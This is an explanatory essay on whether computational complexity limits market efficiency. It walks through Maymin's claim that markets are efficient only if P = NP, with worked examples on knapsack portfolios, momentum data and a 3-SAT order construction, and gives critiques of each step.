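# Computational complexity limits on market efficiency

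## What do "efficient" and "hard to compute" mean?

Economists call a market efficient when its prices reflect the available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn abnormal profits. Computational complexity is the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Finance theory has mostly assumed that working out what information implies takes no time or effort. Since the late 2000s, a small literature has developed on what happens to market efficiency when this takes a lot of computation, or when nobody can do it at all.

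The boldest claim in that literature is that markets are efficient if and only if P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, so Maymin concludes in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2009) that markets are probably inefficient. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge argue in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2011) that a seller can tamper with financial derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on other assets, in ways that buyers may have no feasible way to detect. Judging either claim requires some vocabulary from both finance and computing.

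### Efficient markets

In 1970, Eugene Fama described three forms of the efficient market hypothesis, which differ in what counts as information. Under the weak form, traders cannot use past prices to earn abnormal profit. If three rising days tended to come before a fourth, traders would buy earlier and earlier until the pattern was gone. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, such as company accounts, news and interest rates. The strong form adds private information, such as a merger that only two boards of directors know about. Each form includes the one before it, so if the weak form is false, the other two are false as well.

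Most finance academics accept the weak form, at least for American shares. Maymin cites a 2007 survey by Doran, Peterson and Wright, who wrote to more than 4,500 finance professors. A majority of the nearly 650 usable replies favoured weak-form efficiency, and only 8 percent generally disagreed. About one professor in seven answered, so the survey is a rough guide to opinion.

Market efficiency is hard to test because every test also relies on a model of normal returns. Fama called this the joint hypothesis problem. Suppose a trading rule has earned 9 percent a year, and the model predicts 6 percent for a rule with that much risk. The extra 3 points could mean that the market is inefficient or that the model understates the reward for risk, and the data alone cannot show which. An economist can therefore always defend efficiency by attributing abnormal returns to a flaw in the model, and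 sometimes that explanation will be correct.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz raised a different difficulty in 1980, one that doesn't depend on data. If research costs money and prices reveal everything it finds, a trader who only reads the prices does as well as one who paid for research, without the expense. So nobody pays for research, and prices no longer contain what it would have found. But that situation can't last either, because a lone researcher could then make a great deal of money.

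Let c be the cost of becoming informed, λ the share of traders who pay it, and g(λ) the extra trading profit of an informed trader over an uninformed one, which shrinks as λ grows. When some traders pay and others don't, the market settles where g(λ) = c. Fully informative prices would require g = 0, which cannot happen while c is above zero, so prices must stay wrong by enough for informed traders to recover c.

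This problem can affect the weak form as well as the strong form. Private information costs the most to get and past prices cost almost nothing, but investors also pay to process information, as Maymin recounts Campbell, Lo and MacKinlay noting in 1997. Finding a pattern in a price history can be very expensive even when the history is free. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument works for any positive cost, and it leaves open how large the processing cost can get.

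### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length of its input, n. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. An exponential-time algorithm takes something like 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The same machine would take about 40 trillion years to perform 2ⁿ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

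Faster hardware barely helps the exponential algorithm. On a machine a million times faster, the cubic algorithm can handle inputs of length 10,000 instead of 100 in the same running time, while the exponential one can handle only 120.

Arora and colleagues follow the usual convention of calling polynomial growth in the number of steps feasible and exponential growth infeasible. Many growth rates fall between the two. Their own estimate for factoring an n-digit number, roughly exp(n^(1/3)) steps, grows faster than any polynomial but slower than a true exponential. "Infeasible" is therefore better read as "growing faster than every polynomial". Even this definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful.

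P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time once somebody supplies a proposed solution. The standard example is satisfiability. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

and ask whether some choice of true and false for x, y and z makes the whole thing true. Setting x and z true and y false works, and checking that takes a few seconds. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, and a formula with a few hundred variables has more of them than anyone could ever list. Checking one proposed choice stays easy throughout.

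Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer can also check it. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question. The definition of NP requires an efficient check only for "yes" answers. In finance, a person can show that a profitable trading strategy exists by presenting one for others to test. Market efficiency means that no such strategy exists, which is a "no" answer and can't be demonstrated in the same way.

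Complexity theorists compare problems by reduction, a feasible translation of one problem into another. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match can be translated into satisfiability. Each country gets three variables, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". One clause per country requires at least one colour, and three clauses per border forbid the two neighbours from sharing red, green or blue. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 410 clauses, which has a solution exactly when the map has such a colouring. Any fast method for satisfiability therefore gives a fast method for colouring maps, so satisfiability is at least as hard as map colouring.

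To show that a new problem is hard, researchers translate a problem already thought to be hard into the new one. Translating the new problem into a hard one doesn't show that it is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, and tens of thousands of other problems have since been shown to be NP-complete too. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding a large group of people on a social network who are all friends with one another. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all the others.

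### Hard in the worst case, hard on average

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then every fast algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those formulas could be rare, and the ones people meet in practice could be easy. Maymin grants that modern solvers handle many common cases quickly. Fortnow goes further on the blog Computational Complexity, writing that existing software could handle the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the algorithm that shows it could be too slow to run.

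Average-case hardness is a stronger property. A problem has it when no feasible algorithm can solve typical inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs this property because someone who generates a random key needs nearly all keys to be hard to break, not just a few. Cryptographers also need a way to produce a hard puzzle together with its answer. As far as anyone knows, multiplying two large random primes meets both needs.

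Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would supply either of these things, though either one would imply P ≠ NP. If P = NP, almost all cryptography becomes breakable in theory, according to a former government cryptographer cited in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). But even if P ≠ NP, somebody might find a fast algorithm for factoring.

The difference between worst-case and average-case hardness matters a lot for markets. Nobody designs ordinary price histories to frustrate traders, so a worst-case theorem is weak evidence about them. But someone who builds a security to sell can deliberately choose a hard case. Arora and colleagues therefore make a more specialised assumption than P ≠ NP, that no feasible algorithm detects unusually dense patches hidden inside random graphs (networks of points and links). This average-case assumption could be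 false even if P ≠ NP is true.

### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was an open question as of 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. The date matters because AI systems produced a large amount of mathematics that autumn. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in early October, and Fortnow concluded in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought the question closer to an answer. Later results were more closely related to the subject.

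In late October OpenAI, and then Anthropic, posted refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis was that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which each clause joins three variables or their negations. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm as on the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. The running time still grows far faster than any polynomial, so the result does not refute P ≠ NP. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis were helping to organise an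 independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. A month later a simpler refutation had appeared, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The claimed refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that long. Older texts nevertheless need a small correction. Maymin's remark that satisfiability seems to require checking every possible assignment was standard in 2009, but it no longer looks right as a statement about how running time grows.

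On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant is easy to compute. The new result is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in polynomially many steps. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in the field, but explains that it doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers, and the proof offers no technique for dealing with ordinary computers. Anthropic's version passed a check in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by machine, but according to company documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude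 Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician had checked it.

Experts' confidence that P ≠ NP has hardly changed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his own confidence at 97 percent before these events, 95 percent after the October refutation, and 96 percent after the November proofs. Experts disagree about when a proof will come. A day after that post, in a passage Basu and Sabin quote, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines. Until then, any theorem about markets that begins "if P ≠ NP" depends on an unproven conjecture that nearly all specialists would bet is true.

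### Having information and knowing what follows from it

The number 39888977 is the product of two primes, 7019 and 5683. Arora and colleagues use it to show how multiplying differs from undoing the multiplication. It also shows what is slippery about the word "information". Anyone who sees the product has, in the sense of information theory, everything there is to have about its factors: only one pair of primes fits, so no uncertainty remains. At eight digits a laptop recovers the pair at once. At 1,000 digits, Arora and colleagues write, no device could do it in any plausible amount of time, though whoever did the multiplying knows the answer. (A large quantum computer would change this for factoring, if somebody builds one.)

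Philosophers call this puzzle the problem of logical omniscience. Under standard theories of knowledge and rational belief, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it already knows, but no real agent does. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lists this among the problems that complexity theory helps clarify.

The efficient market hypothesis is ambiguous in the same way. "The available information" could mean everything that follows from the public record, in which case efficient prices may require computations that nobody can carry out. It could also mean only what traders have managed to work out, which makes the hypothesis far easier to satisfy but means that it rules out much less.

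There is some evidence that the gap is real. In 1990 Lo and MacKinlay documented a lead-lag relationship on the New York Stock Exchange, in which some shares' price movements helped predict others'. Anyone could have analysed the price data before then, but Toth and Kertész found in 2006 that the relationship had disappeared since the publication. Maymin cites this case, along with Schwert's 2003 finding that market anomalies generally weaken after researchers publish them, as what one would expect if patterns are hard to find. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Researchers who search enough data will find flukes, which also fade after publication. Faster trading alone could also have eliminated the lag.

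A made-up contract makes the distinction clearer. Suppose somebody publishes a 1,000-digit product of two random primes, and a contract pays $100 if the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. Primes of that size can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a trader who can't factor the number should value the contract at about $50. The public number determines whether the contract is worth $100 or nothing, so a price of $50 is certain to be wrong by $50. But traders limited to known methods on ordinary computers can't tell whether the price is too high or too low, so they can't profit from the error.

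Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory of advanced AI, calls an agent's estimates "epistemically efficient" relative to an observer, within some domain, when the observer cannot predict the direction of their errors. The estimates can be wrong often and by a lot, as long as the observer can't know beforehand which way they err on average. Calling an estimate "efficient" is therefore incomplete without naming the observer. The $50 price is efficient relative to every trader who can't factor the number, but not relative to the person who multiplied the primes, because that person knows whether to buy or sell.

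Efficiency can also be defined relative to computing power. Prices are efficient for a given limit on computing time or memory if no strategy that stays within that limit can profit from them. The same prices may not be efficient at a higher limit.

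## How does the argument that markets are efficient only if P = NP run?

Philip Maymin, then an assistant professor of finance at the Polytechnic Institute of NYU, wrote the first version of his paper in December 2009 and published it in 2011 in the first issue of *Algorithmic Finance*. He still treats the result as established and uses it as one half of a larger theorem in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026).

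According to the paper, most finance professors accept weak-form efficiency, while most complexity theorists expect P ≠ NP. Maymin cites a 2002 poll by William Gasarch in which only 9 of 100 theorists expected P = NP. In NYU's *Assistant Professor Maymin Presents at TEDxNSIT*, he says, "Based on my results, one of those groups must be wrong."

The efficient market hypothesis claims that traders find every pattern in past prices immediately, and that a pattern disappears once traders know about it. Maymin disputes the first claim. He takes no position on the second, except to note that a few investors who keep a pattern to themselves could go on profiting from it.

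### From price records to trading strategies

Suppose a share's price has moved up or down on each of n days. Each day, a trader could have been long (gaining if the price rose), short (gaining if it fell) or neutral, so there are 3ⁿ possible records of positions. That is 59,049 records for ten days and roughly 1.9 × 10¹¹⁹ for 250 days, about a year of trading.

Maymin first asks whether any of these records makes a statistically significant profit after allowing for trading costs and the luck involved in trying so many. Checking one record takes a single pass through the data, so the problem is in NP, but checking all of them takes exponential time. Sharing the work among more investors doesn't help much, because a million times as many could search histories only 12 or 13 days longer in the same time.

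Maymin himself points out a flaw in this version of the argument. The 3ⁿ records always include one that is long on every up day and short on every down day. It earns the maximum profit of n on any history, including a series of coin tosses. Nobody needs to search for it, and it gives no guidance about tomorrow.

He therefore defines a *technical strategy* as a rule that turns the last t price moves into a position:

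S: {0, 1}ᵗ → {−1, 0, +1}

Here 1 is an up move and 0 a down move, and the three outputs mean short, neutral and long. The trader applies the rule to moves 1 to t, then to moves 2 to t + 1, and so on. For simplicity, Maymin then excludes short positions, leaving "long-or-out" strategies, which either own the share or don't.

The lookback window t must stay fixed for the life of a strategy. If the input were the entire history, it would grow by one move every day, and its length would reveal the date. A strategy could then contain a separate instruction for each day, such as "when the history is 57 days long, buy", and so recreate the perfect record. With a fixed window, the same recent pattern always leads to the same position. Maymin adds that real technical strategies usually work this way, since the popular ones look back over a set number of months.

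There are still far too many strategies to test one by one. A window of t moves has 2ᵗ possible patterns, and a long-or-out strategy picks one of two positions for each, which gives 2^(2^t) strategies. That is 16 strategies when t is 2, 256 when t is 3, and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ when t is 10. (The paper gives the number as 2^(t+1), which is too low for any window longer than one move. The correction only makes exhaustive search slower.)

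Whether a profit is abnormal also depends on a model of normal returns, which is Fama's joint hypothesis problem. Maymin handles this with a single number, the critical profit K. Under one economist's model, a strategy might have to earn more than 40 units on a given history before risk and luck stop being good explanations, while another's might require 60. Either way, the problem is to find a strategy that earns more than K. Someone who distrusts patterns found by blind data mining can set K higher. Under some models K equals n, which no strategy can exceed. The argument concerns models in which K is low enough for some strategy to exceed it.

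The question is now precise. Given t and K, does any long-or-out strategy earn more than K on the historical data?

### One asset is easy

For a single asset, Maymin shows that a trader can answer this quickly by tabulating what followed each pattern. Suppose t is 2 and the history has twelve moves: up, up, down, up, up, down, down, up, up, down, up, up. Counting an up move as +1 and a down move as −1 gives this table.

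| Last two moves | Moves that followed | Total | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | down, down, down | −3 | out |
| up, down | up, down, up | +1 | long |
| down, up | up, up, up | +3 | long |
| down, down | up | +1 | long |

The best strategy stays out after two up moves and is long otherwise. It earns 5, while owning the share throughout earns 2. The answer is yes if K is 4 and no if K is 6.

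The choice made after one pattern has no effect on the profit made after another, so the trader can choose the best action for each row separately instead of comparing all 16 strategies. The table never has more rows than the history has moves, so the method stays fast even for long windows. Maymin accepts that if investors had only one asset and only this question to answer, the market could be efficient even if P ≠ NP.

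### Several assets and a budget

Maymin then accounts for the fact that real investors choose among many assets and have limited money. A strategy must now take the same position in any asset that shows the same recent pattern. Investors also can't borrow, so the total price of what they buy must not exceed a budget B. The question becomes whether some long-or-out strategy earns more than K while staying within B.

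With a budget, money spent on one asset isn't available for another, so a trader can no longer go through the table row by row and buy wherever the total is positive.

Computer scientists know this as the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack. Each item u in a set U has a size s(u) and a value v(u), both positive whole numbers. The problem asks whether some subset U′ satisfies

Σ s(u) ≤ B and Σ v(u) ≥ K,

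where both sums run over the items in U′. In Maymin's version, the size is the price of a security after a particular pattern, the value is the return that follows, and U′ is the collection of patterns after which the strategy buys.

The obvious shortcut fails in a small case where an investor has a budget of 10 and can buy any of three assets, but must buy each one whole.

| Asset | Price | Return | Return per unit of price |
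|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |

An investor who takes the best ratio first buys A. That leaves 4, which isn't enough for B or C, so the investor earns 30. Buying B and C instead uses the whole budget and earns 48, so the asset with the best ratio isn't in the best portfolio. If K were 40, an investor who relied on ratios would wrongly conclude that no good enough portfolio exists.

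Three assets have eight combinations, so anybody can check them all. Fifty assets have about 10¹⁵, and each further asset doubles the number. Some methods are faster than listing every combination, but the knapsack problem is NP-complete, so none is fast in every case unless P = NP.

To show that the investor's problem is hard, we have to translate any knapsack problem into a market. Maymin calls his question a rephrasing of the knapsack problem without giving this translation, but it is easy to construct. For any list of items, imagine a market with one asset per item. Each asset cost as much as its item's size, showed a unique pattern of recent moves, and then returned its item's value. Because the patterns are unique, a strategy can buy any combination of assets. A profitable strategy within the budget then exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution, so anyone who could quickly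 answer Maymin's question for every possible market could also quickly solve every knapsack problem.

The imagined market needs at least as many patterns as items. A window of ten moves has 1,024 patterns, which is enough for 1,000 assets but not for 2,000. This helps explain why Maymin must also assume that the window gets longer as the price history does. If investors only ever looked at the last five moves, there would be 32 patterns. Once all 32 had occurred, more history would add no new items to U, so the problem would stop getting harder and complexity theory would have little bearing on it.

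Maymin therefore assumes that t is proportional to n. Investors might, for example, divide 1,000 days of prices into 20 blocks of 50 days and test strategies with a 50-day window. When the history reaches 2,000 days, they test strategies with a 100-day window. The range of strategies that investors consider grows with the history, but each strategy still has a fixed window, so none can achieve the perfect record by counting days.

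Under these assumptions, he argues that if P = NP, investors have a fast way to find any profitable strategy. They trade on these strategies until the profit is gone, and past prices no longer help them find more. If P ≠ NP, no fast method works in every case. Investors may keep up while price histories are short, but the number of possible strategies eventually becomes too large for all investors together to search, and some profitable ones remain unfound.

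### Programming the market

So far the argument links efficiency to P = NP only indirectly, by claiming that investors couldn't make the market efficient otherwise. Maymin thought this might leave readers unsatisfied. If market efficiency implies P = NP, there ought to be a way to use an efficient market to solve hard problems. He describes one for 3-SAT, satisfiability with three-part clauses.

The construction relies on two assumptions about the market. First, prices must reflect the public history of orders as well as past prices. Weak-form efficiency doesn't normally require this, although the New York Stock Exchange already published a database of intraday quotes. Second, exchanges must accept "order-cancels-order" instructions covering up to three different securities. Such an instruction lists alternative trades, and the exchange cancels the rest as soon as one goes through. When Maymin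 was writing, traders could do this only within a single security, for instance by asking to buy at one price or sell at another. He saw no reason why exchanges couldn't offer such orders across several securities in a few decades.

Each variable in the formula becomes a security. A plain variable becomes an order to buy that security, and a negated variable becomes an order to sell it. Each clause becomes a single three-part order. Maymin's example is the formula

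(a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d)

which turns into two orders, placed at the same time:

1. Buy A, buy B or sell C. When one part fills, cancel the other two.
2. Buy A, sell B or buy D. When one part fills, cancel the other two.

The two orders are independent. If the purchase of D goes through, the second order is finished, but the first stays open until one of its own parts fills.

Every order is for the smallest lot allowed, typically 100 shares, to keep the cost down. Its price is the midpoint between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller will accept. If those prices for A are 99.90 and 100.10, the order is to buy at 100.00. This beats the best existing bid but is too low to trade immediately, so the order fills only if the market moves or a seller accepts it. After a fixed time, the trader cancels any open orders and sells whatever they have acquired.

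The trades that go through correspond to a choice of true or false for the variables. If both orders fill by buying A, then a is true, which satisfies both clauses. If the first fills by buying B and the second by buying D, then b and d are true, which also satisfies both. But if the first fills by buying B and the second by selling B, then b would have to be both true and false, so the trades don't correspond to a solution.

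If some way of filling all the orders guarantees an overall profit after transaction costs, Maymin argues that an efficient market should find it, because nobody in such a market leaves a guaranteed profit untaken. He also states, without deriving it, that such a profit exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The person who placed the orders could then tell whether the formula has a solution by watching what the market does.

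The procedure is fast, since the number of orders equals the number of clauses and the waiting time doesn't depend on the formula. If it worked for every formula, an efficient market would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Concluding that P = NP also requires assuming that an ordinary computer could imitate the market's traders and machines without slowing down too much.

Maymin notes a similarity with earlier work on betting. In 2007 Chen, Fortnow, Nikolova and Pennock showed that it is NP-hard to find risk-free combinations among bets of the form "horse A will beat horse B". They studied how hard it is to match other people's orders. Maymin assumes that an efficient market has already matched the orders and tries to use the result.

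### More data, more anomalies

If P ≠ NP, Maymin expects more anomalies, or more profitable ones, where there is more price data. He says he isn't trying to settle whether markets are efficient or whether P = NP. He looks for this pattern in momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. He wants an anomaly that investors hadn't known about, because retesting a familiar strategy on a longer history is quick. That rules out value investing, since people have always looked for shares that seem cheap.

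The figures come from *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1993). Each month, their strategy ranks shares by their returns over the previous six months, buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth. Maymin took the average return six months later in three periods and compared it with the number of monthly share records that CRSP, a large database of American share prices, had accumulated by the end of each period.

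| Period | Return after six months | Cumulative records |
|---|---|---|
| 1927–40 | −6.56% | 125,000 |
| 1941–65 | 3.65% | 459,000 |
| 1965–89 | 5.10% | 1,753,000 |

The amount of data almost quadrupled from each period to the next, and the return rose each time. Maymin presents this as an illustration and acknowledges that investors' computers also improved a great deal during the last period.

It's a weak illustration. With only three periods, anything that grew over the twentieth century would fit the returns just as well. The loss in the first period isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and Jegadeesh and Titman trace the poor results of those years to the volatile markets of the 1930s. Many of the losing shares were close to bankruptcy, and they rebounded most when the market turned. In July 1932 the market index they used rose 43 percent and the strategy lost 40 percent. They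 also describe the returns from 1941 to 1964, their dates for the middle period, as very similar to the later ones, even though the database had almost quadrupled.

Maymin predicts that momentum should have been more profitable after December 1972, when CRSP added Nasdaq shares and more than doubled the number of shares it covered, but his table doesn't divide the data at that date. Jegadeesh and Titman report average returns of 1.23 percent a month for 1965–69 and 1.09 percent for 1970–74, followed by −0.44, 1.27 and 1.62 percent for the next three five-year periods. Returns therefore averaged about 1.2 percent a month up to 1974 and 0.8 percent afterwards. The drop goes against the prediction, but five-year averages are noisy, so it could easily be chance. Jegadeesh and Titman's sample for these years also contained only shares from the New York and American exchanges, so the strategy never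 traded the Nasdaq shares that account for much of the growth in Maymin's count.

Maymin's prediction extends beyond momentum to anomalies in general. As price data accumulate, investors should leave more and more anomalies undiscovered. Price histories get longer over time, and finer as exchanges record trades more often. A year of daily prices has about 250 moves, while a year of minute-by-minute prices has about 97,500. If investors test windows one-twentieth as long as the history, the window grows from about 12 moves to almost 5,000. Maymin compares this to piling more hay onto a haystack that contains one needle.

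## Is that argument sound?

The argument fails as a theorem about markets, because a market can be efficient even if P ≠ NP and inefficient even if P = NP. Parts of the argument still hold, though, and some common objections to it are weaker than they seem.

Early reactions were short. *Claims that some people find very interesting*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, remarked that points like this "seem to be rediscovered every ten years or so". It also asked what had become of Alain Lewis, a mathematical economist who argued in the 1980s that parts of standard economic theory call for computations no machine can perform. In July 2026 the same blog filed Maymin's sequel under "Claims…". More specific criticism comes from readers of a quantum computing blog and from Edward Weinberger, who teaches in the NYU department where Maymin wrote the paper. The objections not attributed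 to a critic come from working through the paper's own definitions and numbers, and most can be checked by hand.

### A market with nothing to find

Suppose a share's price moves are independent tosses of a fair coin. Past moves then carry no information about the next one, so every technical strategy has an expected profit of zero, however much computing power the trader has. This market is weak-form efficient whether or not P = NP, so market efficiency can't imply P = NP.

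The argument goes wrong when it infers that some profitable strategy remains unfound because investors cannot check every strategy. If P ≠ NP, no fast method answers Maymin's question correctly for every possible market, but this doesn't imply that any particular market contains a profitable strategy.

He could answer that by "efficiency" he means that investors would find any pattern there might be. That would save the theorem, but only by changing what it is about. The coin-toss market would then count as inefficient even though nobody, with any computer, could make money from its past prices. I doubt many of the finance professors who endorsed weak-form efficiency meant this.

 

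Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, starts from the same difficulty but reaches the opposite conclusion. He calls a market efficient for a given participant if none of the information available to that participant helps them decide what to trade. If working out what past prices imply takes more computation than anyone can manage, nobody profits from them, and the market is efficient in practice. Maymin and Weinberger mostly disagree about whether a profit that nobody can find counts against efficiency. If prices followed a rule but looked random to every feasible test, Maymin would call the market inefficient and Weinberger would call it efficient.

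### Fitting a strategy to the past

Real prices aren't coin tosses, so they may contain patterns. But Maymin asks whether some strategy would have made money on past data, and a trader needs one that will make money in the future.

His assumption that the lookback window grows in proportion to the history makes this gap very wide. With 1,000 days of prices and a 50-day window, there are 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, about 10¹⁵, but the history contains only 950 windows that are followed by another move. If the moves are coin tosses, the chance that any two of those windows match is less than one in two billion. Each row of the table therefore has a single entry, and the best strategy holds the asset before every up move and holds nothing before every down move.

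This is the perfect record that the fixed window was meant to exclude. The strategy doesn't need to count days, because a 50-day pattern identifies a day as well as a date does. The record is also useless for deciding whether to buy tomorrow, because tomorrow's pattern will almost certainly be new, and for every strategy with a perfect record that buys tomorrow, another with the same record stays out.

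The critical profit K is supposed to allow for luck of this kind. On coin-toss data, the best strategy earns one unit for each up move, which is about 475 units over 950 moves, and only about one history in twenty gives more than 500. A sensible K would therefore be about 500. With that K, anyone can check whether some strategy earns more than K by counting whether the price rose on more than 500 of the 950 moves.

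By the same figures, a 50-day window allows 2^(2^50) strategies, but those that differ only on patterns that never occurred earn the same return. The strategies can therefore produce at most 2⁹⁵⁰ different results on one asset's history. That is still far too many to test one by one, so Maymin is right that exhaustive search is hopeless.

However, Maymin doesn't need such a long window. A history of n moves contains at most about n patterns per asset, and a window of about log₂ n moves allows n different patterns. For 1,000 days, that is about ten moves. Longer windows mostly add patterns that never occur in the history. Maymin writes that the only technical requirement is for t to grow as n grows, so he could have assumed this slower growth.

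Correcting his count of strategies strengthens his argument here. With t = log₂ n, his figure of 2^(t+1) gives only 2n strategies, which a computer could check quickly. The correct figure, 2^(2^t), gives 2ⁿ, which is too many to check one by one when n is large.

### How hard is the investor's knapsack?

The knapsack problem is NP-complete, but it is one of the easier NP-complete problems to deal with in practice. A method called dynamic programming solves it exactly by working out the best return for every budget up to the real one, adding one asset at a time. Let V(i, b) be the best return from the first i assets with a budget of b. Then

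V(i, b) = max{ V(i − 1, b), vᵢ + V(i − 1, b − sᵢ) },

where sᵢ is the price of asset i and vᵢ is its return. The investor either leaves asset i out, or buys it and spends the rest as well as possible on the earlier assets. The second option applies only when the asset costs no more than b.

In the earlier example, asset A costs 6 and returns 30, while B and C each cost 5 and return 24. The budget is 10.

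| Assets considered | Budget 0–4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6–9 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B | 0 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 24 | 30 | 48 |

The 48 comes from buying C for 5 and spending the remaining 5 on B. The row above already gives B as the best use of that 5, so the investor doesn't have to list the combinations.

For 50 assets and a budget of $10,000, counted in whole dollars, the table has about half a million entries, while there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of assets. This doesn't show that P = NP, because complexity theorists measure the input by its length in digits. Adding a digit to the budget barely lengthens the input but makes the table ten times as large. The hard cases therefore involve numbers with far more digits than share prices have.

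An investor who does face long numbers can round them. For any error ε, a standard approximation scheme finds a portfolio that stays within the budget and earns at least 1 − ε times the best possible return. Its running time is polynomial in both the number of assets, N, and 1/ε.

The scheme rounds each return down to a multiple of εv/N, where v is the largest return from any single affordable asset. It then builds a table of the lowest cost of reaching each total return. Rounding loses less than εv/N per asset, and so less than εv in total. Since the best portfolio earns at least v, the loss is less than a fraction ε of the best return. With 1,000 assets and an error of 1 percent, the table has about N³/ε = 10¹¹ entries, which a machine filling in a billion entries a second would finish in under two minutes.

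Maymin anticipated the objection that approximations are good enough. He grants that algorithms can get very close to the best answer and that markets can get very close to efficiency. But he argues that this matters little in finance, because even knowing that 99 percent of strategies don't work wouldn't make a market efficient, and practitioners would badly want to find the others.

The argument is a good reply to the claim that modern software solves most hard problems, since the few strategies the software misses could be very profitable. It doesn't address the approximation scheme, which guarantees 99 percent of the best profit, not a correct verdict on 99 percent of strategies. If the best portfolio earns 1,000, the scheme finds one that earns at least 990. The scheme can leave the yes-or-no question open only when the return it finds is within about 1 percent of K, and no economist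 knows the right K that precisely.

Maymin takes approximation more seriously in his later work. In his 2026 paper on collusion, where firms tacitly keep prices high, he says that the hardness of detecting cheats exactly doesn't protect competition if approximate detection is good enough. He also assumes that detection is hard in the cases a market actually produces, which he describes as "strictly stronger than P ≠ NP". The 2011 argument needs a similar assumption but lacks one.

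Weinberger objects that Maymin looks only for good moments to enter a trade, although a trader makes no profit until closing it. The objection is only partly fair. A technical strategy gives a new position after every move, so going from long to out closes the trade. But in the knapsack version, each pattern has a "future return", and Maymin doesn't say how long the investor waits for it.

The knapsack version of the budget adds up the price of everything the strategy buys, as though money spent in March could not be available again in June. Applying the budget separately each day would be more realistic. Two patterns would then conflict if they ever appeared on the same day in two shares that the investor couldn't afford together.

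This change would help Maymin. Choosing the best patterns without a conflict includes, as a special case, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. That problem is NP-complete, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a rough approximation in every case. So with a better model of the budget, rounding would no longer be an easy way around the hardness, though the problem would still be hard only in the worst case.

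### Orders that contradict each other

Maymin's second argument, in which a trader uses an efficient market to solve 3-SAT, fails on his own example. The first of his two orders includes buying B at the midpoint price, and the second includes selling B at the same price. An exchange that received both instructions would either trade them against each other immediately or cancel one under a rule against self-trading.

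Maymin writes that the orders won't produce an instant trade unless the market moves. That is true only if no variable appears both plain and negated in the formula. Any such formula is trivial to satisfy by making every plain variable true and every negated one false.

The problem is worse when the formula has no solution. With three variables there are eight possible clauses that use each variable once, from (a or b or c) to (not a or not b or not c). Any assignment of true or false to the variables violates exactly one of these clauses, so the formula containing all eight has no solution. Yet all eight orders can fill, four by buying A and four by selling A. A trader who sees these trades learns that they were contradictory, but not whether some other set of trades would have been consistent.

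An exchange could cancel every order to sell A as soon as an order to buy A filled. That would prevent contradictions, but an early trade could then rule out the only solution. If the formula requires a to be false and the price of A dips first, the trader buys A and the remaining orders can never all fill.

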